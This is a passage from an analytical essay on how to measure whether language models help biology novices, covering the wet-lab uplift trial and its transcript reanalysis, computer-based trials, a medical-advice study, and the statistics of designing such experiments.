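The closest published experiment is again Lucchetti and colleagues' study of programming students. They replaced the students' terms for 12 programming concepts with alternatives and ran the original and edited prompts on two Llama 3.1 models. Standard terms didn't reliably raise the success rate, and some less standard terms lowered it, mostly by a little. This is evidence against a large effect of vocabulary, but only in one field and on models from 2024. Because the study changed only single terms, it doesn't settle what rewriting the whole prompt would do.

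The main danger in a rewrite is that it adds knowledge. If a beginner reports that a loaf is flat and heavy, a rewriter who knows baking may call it underproofed, which sounds more expert but also contains the diagnosis. If the model then answers better, the researchers will blame the beginner's voice when the beginner's question actually contained less information. In the programming study, even a one-word swap changed the content as well as the wording. Replacing "return" with "print" lowered success, but the two words mean different things to a programmer.

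The rewriter should therefore not know the answer to the question. Someone else, who does not know which version is which, can list the facts and the request in each message, and the researchers can repair or discard any pair whose lists differ. This check also catches the opposite mistake, where the rewrite drops a clumsily worded detail that mattered and so hides real degradation.

Any rewriting may clear up an ambiguity, so the same rewriter should also paraphrase each message in a novice voice. Submitting the original messages twice also helps, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

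Long conversations are harder to replay because a novice's second message responds to the model's first answer and may no longer make sense if that answer changes. Researchers could let another model play the novice, but when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the medical models scored better and the results matched those of real people only weakly. Replaying only the first messages avoids these problems, but it would miss any degradation that builds up over days.

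To isolate the effect of weaker questions, researchers can have experts write questions about the same tasks, then put the experts' and novices' questions in the same voice. This is the comparison between 80 and 60. The experts should use only the facts the novices had, since they may otherwise build part of the solution into a question. Comparing whole tasks is also fairer than comparing single messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 of the opening messages lacked necessary information, but in seven of those conversations the participant supplied more symptoms later.

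To test whether novices make weaker use of the answers they get, researchers can give novices and experts identical answers, some with known errors. Experts might succeed without any help, so each group also needs members who get no answers, to show how much the answers add. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) has suitable measures from legal work. It counts the cases where people with an AI assistant followed a wrong recommendation and unaided people got the point right. It also counts the cases where assisted people agreed with a correct recommendation and unaided people got the point wrong. Its reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Running the same counts on novices and experts would test Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox directly.

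If the answers are fixed, nobody can ask follow-up questions, which may be how novices recover from confusion. Dense answers would also favour the experts, so the study should include a plain version with the same facts.

A study could measure how much novices lose through lack of prompting skill by teaching a random half of them when to consult a model, what to tell it and how to follow up. The other half would need equal time learning to search the internet, because the extra attention alone might raise the trained group's scores. OpenAI trained all the volunteers in its 2024 study, so its results can't show what the training added.

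Training would probably improve how people ask questions and check answers, as well as increase how much they ask. To isolate the effect of too little use, researchers could require another group to consult the model on every task, with no advice on how. The trained group is still worth including, because someone planning harm could practise too.

### Why replaying messages beats a larger trial

Researchers could instead look for degradation by running a bigger trial. One arm would use the model as usual, and software would rewrite the other arm's messages in an expert voice before the model saw them. In the invented example, 40% of tasks would succeed in the first arm and 44.4% in the second. If each person attempts one task, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

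n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this kind of approximation, and the variance term follows from the standard error for separate samples in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The result is 1,974 people per arm, or nearly 4,000 in all, compared with 153 in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

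A replay compares two answers to the same question. Suppose the rewrite turns a wrong answer into a right one for 10% of questions, and a right answer into a wrong one for 4%. The net gain δ is 6 points, as in the example, and the share of answers that change, d, is 14%. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives the formula for such pairs, which it credits to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor:

n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

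With d = 0.14 and δ = 0.06, this comes to 303 questions. The researchers need 606 model answers and graders to score them, but no new volunteers.

Part of the saving comes from scoring answers instead of completed tasks. The gap in answer scores is 6 points (54% versus 60%), compared with 4.4 points for completed tasks (40% versus 44.4%), because weaker use of the answers has not yet narrowed it. Even so, researchers would need about 1,065 questions per voice if each voice had a separate set. Asking the same questions in both voices and comparing the paired results reduces that to 303, because questions that are easy or hard in both versions no longer add noise.

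The price is that a replay measures only the answers. It cannot show whether novices would complete more tasks with the better ones.

The saving also shrinks if many answers change by chance. If 20% improved and 14% worsened, the net gain would still be 6 points, but the replay would need 739 questions. Averaging the scores of several answers to each version reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. But ten answers to one question still count as one question, as do several rewrites of the same message, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

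The same problem arises when one participant supplies many messages, because a person's messages tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of questions per participant, and ρ measures how alike the results from one participant are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of ρ in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide. Applied to the 303 questions, the correction gives these totals:

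| Questions per participant | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 303 | 364 | 425 | 546 |
| 10 | 303 | 440 | 576 | 849 |
| 50 | 303 | 1,046 | 1,788 | 3,273 |

With ten questions each and a ρ of 0.10, the researchers need messages from 58 people. Increasing that to 50 questions each only reduces the number to 36, so collecting more messages from the same participants helps little. The most demanding case in the table requires 110 people, far fewer than in the larger trial.

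The relevant ρ describes how the answers change between versions, so an ordinary trial can't provide it. Pairing should lower ρ because it removes stable differences in ability. But people write differently, and someone who writes in a very inexpert way may gain from the rewrite on every message, which would raise ρ. A small pilot could estimate ρ. Tasks also create clusters, so hundreds of messages about the same eight tasks contain less information than their number suggests. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error three times the naive one.

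### When novices do not sound like novices

All of this assumes that novices write like novices, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a case where they did not in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* The study recruited 16 users of a business software platform to answer questions from its certification exams with the help of an AI assistant. Each person had ten minutes for each of two sets of eight questions, one with the ordinary assistant and one with a version that tailored its answers to the user's level. Three experts never consulted the assistant, which left five novices, four intermediate users and four experts.

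From earlier queries on the platform, the team expected people with more expertise to write longer messages with more technical terms. In the exam, the novices did so:

| Average | Novices | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per person | 17.6 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Similarity to the exam's wording (0–100) | 74.7 | 72.8 | 67.5 |
| Technical terms per query | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| Expertise as judged by a language model (0–2) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

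The novices' queries were also about twice as long as the other groups'. Participants were told not to copy the questions, but novices often did so almost word for word. Li and colleagues suggest that the novices did not know how to break a problem down, so they gave the assistant the whole problem. Experts mostly used the assistant to check what they already believed. The novices also sent the most queries, so too little use does not explain why they gained less.

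Five novices is a very small sample, and their roughly 88 queries are not independent, so the exact figures mean little. But the study does show that how expert a person sounds may not match how expert they are, even when no one is trying to deceive the model. It also suggests that sounding like an expert isn't enough to get an expert's results. On questions where they consulted the ordinary assistant, novices scored 49.2% and experts 68.3%, though the experts also knew more to begin with.

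Uplift studies often give participants tasks written by specialists. If novices paste in that text, the model receives a specialist's prose, so degraded answers can explain little of their low scores. The novices' own voice is more likely to show when something goes wrong in the laboratory and they have to describe it. Degradation could therefore be slight during planning and larger during troubleshooting. Before correcting a result for voice, researchers should ask blind raters to guess the writer's expertise from the logged messages. A would-be attacker has no task sheet to copy, so a trial that supplies one may overstate the help that a novice writing in their own words would get.

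## The 153-novice laboratory trial and the reanalysis of its transcripts

Hong and colleagues told the novices in their laboratory trial what to produce but gave them no protocols or definitions of terms. The novices therefore had little specialist text to paste into the models and mostly had to ask questions in their own words. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when it appeared in February 2026, and access to models did not significantly improve its main outcome. In November 2026, a second team reported, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations, that wrong advice from the models partly explained this result.

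### What the novices had to do

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment. Then 76 people worked with the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges.

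The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could not study the subject between sessions. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year.

The five tasks represented parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The fifth was measuring RNA. Participants had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Staff gave no technical help. So few people passed the warm-up at first that the team added an easier standard on the second day to let them move on.

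### What they achieved

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without. The percentages who succeeded were:

| Task | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture | 55.3 | 68.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, so the usual two-sided test would have given a weaker result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out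 people who dropped out after assignment, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

Models also seemed to help people get started. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the arm with models completed each step except the final one of molecular cloning.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

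Hong and colleagues take the upper end of that interval as evidence against a very large effect. That seems fair for an average task, but the ratio can't be large for easy tasks. If 78% of people succeed without a model, even perfect help can multiply the success rate by only 1.28. A typical ratio across easy and hard tasks could therefore be modest even if models helped a great deal with the hardest ones.

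The main result is also weaker evidence against uplift than the success rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without may suggest. The team chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

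Success rates in molecular cloning fell furthest short of the team's assumptions, and it was the only task on which people with models did worse than people without them. The team had expected models to help more with cloning than with either of the other core tasks, assuming success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them. The success rate in cell culture was close to the 53% assumed for the control arm, although Hong and colleagues describe it as much higher than anticipated.

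### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
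| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the virologists, who know the work best, were the most optimistic about what beginners could do with a search engine. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, or pictured beginners with a teacher.

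Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. They evidently thought the trial was relevant to the risk, but did not expect the risk to rise in proportion to the measured uplift.

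### What the usage data can show

Participants with access to the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with language models than with any single website. Even so, both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models grew more confident that models would have helped.

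Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants lacked the skill to get good work from a model. One sign is that 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might help a model diagnose it. The true share may be lower because the count excludes Claude, whose logs did not include uploaded files. Participants who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture, and METR acknowledges that more data would be needed to know whether images help.

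Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). An increase of one standard deviation in use per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. This interval includes both moderately lower odds and more than doubled odds, so it is too wide to support Hong and colleagues' claim that people who used the models more did not perform better.

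Prior experience with models did not detectably change the effect of access either. If anything, experienced users gained less. The odds ratio for access was multiplied by 0.57 for each additional standard deviation of self-reported experience, with an interval of 0.28 to 1.16. These analyses cover only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

Even precise figures would not show how much heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models. People who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which makes heavy users look unsuccessful. People who are determined to succeed may also ask more, which has the opposite effect. Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose 40 participants struggle with the manual work and 40 find it easy, and that heavy use of a model raises everyone's chance of success by 10 points:

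| Participants | Heavy users | Their success rate | Light users | Their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 30 | 50% | 10 | 40% |
| Finding it easy | 10 | 90% | 30 | 80% |
| All | 40 | 60% | 40 | 70% |

Heavy users succeeded less often overall, even though heavy use helped every group. The volume of use also does not measure prompting skill, since a skilled user may get in three messages what a less skilled one gets in thirty. The four-hour course cannot be used to measure the effect of skill either, because participants in both arms took it.

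None of these data come from a test of answer degradation. Nobody put the same question to the same model in two voices, and there is no reported measure of how participants wrote. Their voices probably varied little, because all of them needed enough English to follow technical instructions and most were university students. Prior experience with models is a poor proxy for voice, since someone can use a model daily and still write like a beginner in biology. Switching off the safety classifiers removed one reason for refusals, but not any caution trained into the models themselves.

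### What the notebooks and transcripts added

METR had asked in its post how anyone could search hundreds of pages of conversation for wrong advice from models. Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tried to do this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reconstructed each participant's timeline from the trial's records and compared it with the conversations.

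They began with a part of molecular cloning that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and decide how to join them. A model with the right information could in principle do all of this, and the participants' notebooks made it fairly easy to check whether the choice was correct.

In the original analysis, 60 people in the arm with models requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA. Hands-on work therefore seemed to defeat nearly four in five of those who reached it. But the original coding counted a request as correct if the right pieces were among those requested, and many people had asked for several others as well. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person according to what they actually used in their last attempt. The 77 people with models then divide as follows:

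| Outcome in molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people tried something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 65 who failed, 31 had made a wrong choice before the hands-on work began, and 17 had chosen correctly but failed later.

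The recoding has two weaknesses. It would count someone as having chosen badly even if they first used the right pieces, failed in the lab and then switched to the wrong ones. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have reached 41% with the right design. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that the rate could be "as high as" 41%.

A participant's wrong choice also doesn't prove that a model gave wrong advice, since the participant may never have asked a model or may have ignored a correct answer. The transcripts provide some of the missing evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with access to models submitted their first request for materials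 sooner than the control arm, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

The table covers only people who had models. In the control arm, where people had no model, 14 of 76 succeeded at molecular cloning. Bad advice can explain why the models failed to raise that number, but not why the task was so hard for everyone.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. They also found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than newer models do. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

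### Limited ability, missing facts or voice

The incorrect advice could have come from models that could not solve the problem, from questions that lacked necessary facts, or from the way the novices wrote.

Limited model ability is a plausible explanation, because the choice depended on comparing long DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues cite specialized biology systems that have since reduced errors in sequence analysis. But they had chosen the trial's models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included cloning problems. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that model scores on one such test have risen above the human level, but warns that the human figure has limitations. Models that do well on exam questions about cloning can still fail if a novice leaves out information that an exam question would supply. For example, a model cannot choose between pieces of DNA without seeing their sequences.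 Rodriguez and colleagues expected correct advice only where the model had sufficient context.

Voice seems the least likely main cause, because a request that consists mostly of pasted sequences contains few clues about its writer. But the trial does not rule out that a beginner's wording led a model to give a brief, general answer where a specialist would have received a full analysis.

Giving newer models the novices' original messages would keep the facts and wording the same, so any improvement would have to come from the model. But it would not show which weakness the newer model had overcome. Its advice might become more accurate because it analysed sequences better, guessed or asked for missing facts, or was less affected by amateurish wording. The phrase "low-quality prompts" is ambiguous in the same way, since a prompt can be poor because it omits a sequence or because it is badly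 written.

Researchers could separate the causes by comparing the original messages with versions that add only the missing facts and versions that change only the voice, as in the replay described earlier. This part of the trial suits such a test unusually well because every participant worked from the same bank of DNA and researchers know exactly which facts a complete question needed.

### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

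Some readers took the trial to confirm that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing dangerous biology, however good their chatbot is. Hong and colleagues give this view some support, suggesting that people may learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination better from a demonstration than from text. That would fit the popularity of YouTube in both arms of the trial.

SecureBio answered this argument a week before the reanalysis appeared, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). The paper objects that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, that learning to follow a whole protocol and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. It accepts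 that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

Much of their evidence concerns people who had teachers. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly contest in engineering biological systems. Those figures show that ordinary students can learn the skills, but they are weak evidence that someone working alone and in secret could.

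The trial is better evidence on that point, because its participants had no teacher. Within eight weeks, about four in five had mastered the warm-up, and more than half of the control arm had succeeded at cell culture, which specialists traditionally learn from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But few people in either arm managed virus production, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning design failed to complete the hands-on work within the time allowed.

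The reanalysis weakens the claim that manual skill alone explains the result, but it fits the other half of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, that people without training cannot tell good guidance from bad. Many novices began lab work with a wrong design, and few could have spotted the error by reading the design. The need for manual skill should hold up better as a barrier as models improve, though the trial suggests that this barrier is lower than its defenders assume.

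### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study supports examining how people fail as well as how often. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports on ten employees with no laboratory experience who had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without it. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three of the people with the model and two of those without it.

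Differences of one or two people could easily be due to chance. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes helping them write another prompt, so the results partly reflect the staff's skill.

In an early version of the study, participants using a model with vision and speech repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A beginner could notice this error but not correct it. The final version of the study avoided the problem, but participants complained that o1's long, detailed answers slowed them down.

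The Los Alamos team argues from this experience that uplift studies should not depend on statistical significance, because participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation and a yes-or-no test discards most of what researchers could learn from a trial. They recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording the mistakes in each. Researchers could then use the points where models helped or misled people to build quick tests for each new model release.

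The reanalysis of the larger trial supports much of this. Notebooks and conversations showed a problem that wasn't visible in the success rates, and that suggests what newer models might change. But the Los Alamos team goes too far in dismissing formal comparison. Without a control arm, nobody would know that people using only the internet did as well at molecular cloning as people with misleading advice.

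Their rule of thumb for sample size is also weak. They suggest dividing 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, a study would need at least 100 people with the model, which they treat as enough to detect an uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But how often attackers give up is a separate quantity from how often a model helps. And if a model helps 1% of users, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

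### Prospects for a repeat

In its summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit Active Site commits to repeating and refining the method. In early November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as being in the future.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated. Their median forecast for the arm with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had started with an unworkable design.

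By a rough calculation, better advice could mean the 2030 figure is reached sooner. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed molecular cloning instead of 12. That might at best double the share who completed all three tasks, from 5.2% to about 11%.

A repeat trial of the same size would probably miss even that improvement. Reliably detecting the difference between 6.6% and 11% would take roughly 700 people in each arm, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for two separate arms. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result when so few succeed. A second trial could therefore find "no significant uplift" again, even if newer models had doubled the number of novices who finished. Comparing the arms on each step would be more informative, particularly if the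 researchers checked what people in both arms used.

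## Computer-based trials where the model alone beat the assisted novice

In the laboratory trial, a lack of manual skill could hide whatever help a model gave. Tasks done entirely at a computer avoid that problem, and the measured uplift on them is much larger. Zhang and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. Novices with models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and on some they beat experts. But on most sets where a comparison was possible, the best model alone did better than novices with models. Worse answers to novices are one of several possible reasons.

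### How the trial worked

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran the trial with SecureBio and university researchers. One cohort had ten people from outside science and engineering, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between two conditions: using the models and using the internet alone. The other cohort had 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program in Python but had little or no experience with complex biology experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single long task.

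People in the treatment condition could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. They had up to an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and their confidence in it.

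Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. That average also covers very different results on different tasks. These are the mean scores, as percentages:

| Task set | Internet alone | With models | Experts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
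| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| Long-form virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

A dash marks a score that the paper gives only in a chart or not at all. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, much less than the novices were allowed, so the comparison favors the novices. Every row except the last depends on the same ten people.

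The gap between models and assisted novices depends on which model the novices are compared with. On the pathogen questions, they did about as well as the average model. The best model is a harder standard, and Scale Labs' summary of the trial says the "best standalone LLM" often outperformed assisted novices. A novice can't know beforehand which model will do best on a given set of questions, and participants spread their messages across many models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, received only a third of them. Some of the gap may therefore come from novices using weaker models.

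### The two exceptions

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Assisted novices beat even the best model on it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems.

That may be true, but the evidence is thin. The trial used only 18 of these questions, with one participant for each. A score of 27.8% equals five correct answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% is equivalent to about four. A few novices also found the exact questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early to limit the effect on the results.

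On the long-form virology task, models made no significant difference, and the control group's average was slightly higher. The researchers had given every participant a published paper containing the method the task was based on, so much of the work was reading that paper, which left less for a model to add.

Comparing participants with models working alone is especially difficult here. The instructions for human participants mistakenly left out a section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria in the final part, so the researchers graded people on the other seven. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. A model can therefore score below a novice because it refused, which is not evidence of how well the novice used it.

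### Did novices fail to draw out the models' best work?

Zhang and colleagues infer from the gap that users "were not eliciting the strongest available contributions" from the models. They also suggest under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a model's advice when it would have led to a better result.

Their evidence comes mostly from participants' notes, which language models searched for signs of particular behaviours. The notes showed at least one request for a direct answer in 80.5% of cases, an attempt to check what a model had written in 83.1%, and doubt about which model to trust in 51.9%. These percentages work out as fractions of 77, but the trial had only 57 participants, so the analysis must have counted some people more than once. Doing something once was enough to be counted, so the percentages don't show how often each behaviour happened.

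The novices plausibly relied too little on the models. On the virology questions, people without models scored only 5.1%, so a novice who overruled a model on instinct would usually have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But people probably defer more readily when several models agree, and models probably agree more often on questions they can answer. Deference could then correlate with high scores without causing them.

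Participants can check a model's answer without under-relying on it. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a virology question and researched it further, which was sensible because at least one of the models had to be wrong. To measure under-reliance, researchers would need to count the questions on which a model gave the right answer and the participant submitted a different one. The trial's software logged the messages sent to the chat models, so a count may be possible, but Zhang and colleagues did not report one.

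The notes also suggest that participants may not have told the model to find every correct answer. Many of the tests asked for every true statement in a list, and the prompts for models working alone made this clear. One participant complained that a model had looked for the best-matching answers instead of all the possible ones. If a question has three correct statements and the model picks only the best one, its advice is good but the answer is still marked wrong.

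Poor prompting is a less obvious explanation here than it would be for ordinary novices. Some people in both cohorts had tested language models or written prompts before, and the paper describes its participants as ranging up to expert red teamers, who probe models for weaknesses. Most of those who did the written tasks were in-person staff. The participants' experience should have narrowed the gap between them and the models, so less practised novices might have fallen further behind. The measured uplift may also be too high for people who have never tried to get difficult answers out of a chatbot.

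Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The small sample is a more serious limitation. Each long task had about 15 participants across both conditions, so one unusually able person could noticeably change a group's average.

### How pasted questions can hide degradation

The novices and the models working alone received the same questions, which specialists had written with technical terms and a full list of possible answers. The researchers counted pasting a question into a model as a direct request, so at least some of the 80.5% who made direct requests probably pasted the questions. Like the exam questions that novices copied in Li and colleagues' study, those messages contained little to suggest that the user was a beginner.

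Answer degradation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, but the trial could have missed degradation that would appear if novices worded their questions freely. Novices would have used their own words mainly in follow-up questions, after the model already had the technical facts. Hong and colleagues raise a similar problem with benchmarks such as the virology test. Experts write the questions, but people often take the scores to predict how useful a model would be to novices.

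In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers answer 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of GPT-4o or a small Llama model. The researchers then looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer.

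In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message was not a close copy of the test question. Many people asked a related but different question, often leaving out a fact needed to solve the problem. Chang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to the change in prompts. That seems right, but a person who rewords a question changes its voice as well as its content, and the study did not separate the effects of the two.

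The test format can also account for a large part of the apparent gap between a model and its users. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, the models' scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer freely, the average difference was 10 points.

### The Oxford medical trial

The trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues at Oxford recruited ordinary members of the public and had nearly 23 times as many participants as the biology trial. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. Three doctors wrote the ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

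The results for each model, in percent, were:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when tested alone and the best in conversation, although the differences in conversation were within the margin of error. Standalone scores were evidently a poor guide to which model would help people most.

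The trial's choice of measure inflates the gap of about 60 points between models and people. A response counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be counted as correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while people listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers. If people had picked 1.33 conditions at random from the models' suggestions, they would have dropped about 40% of the relevant ones. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, where models and people had to choose a single option. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and people using them less than 44.2%. With Llama 3, the difference was not statistically significant.

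People with models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

In as many as nine of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, participants may never have given the model enough information. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted what they had left out.

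The other large loss came from people ignoring the models' advice, although most of the conditions the models suggested were wrong. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first answered correctly, then added wrong answers as the person gave more detail.

Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." This puts too much of the responsibility on users. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The advice may have differed because of wording, a small difference in content or chance, but one pair of messages isn't enough to tell which.

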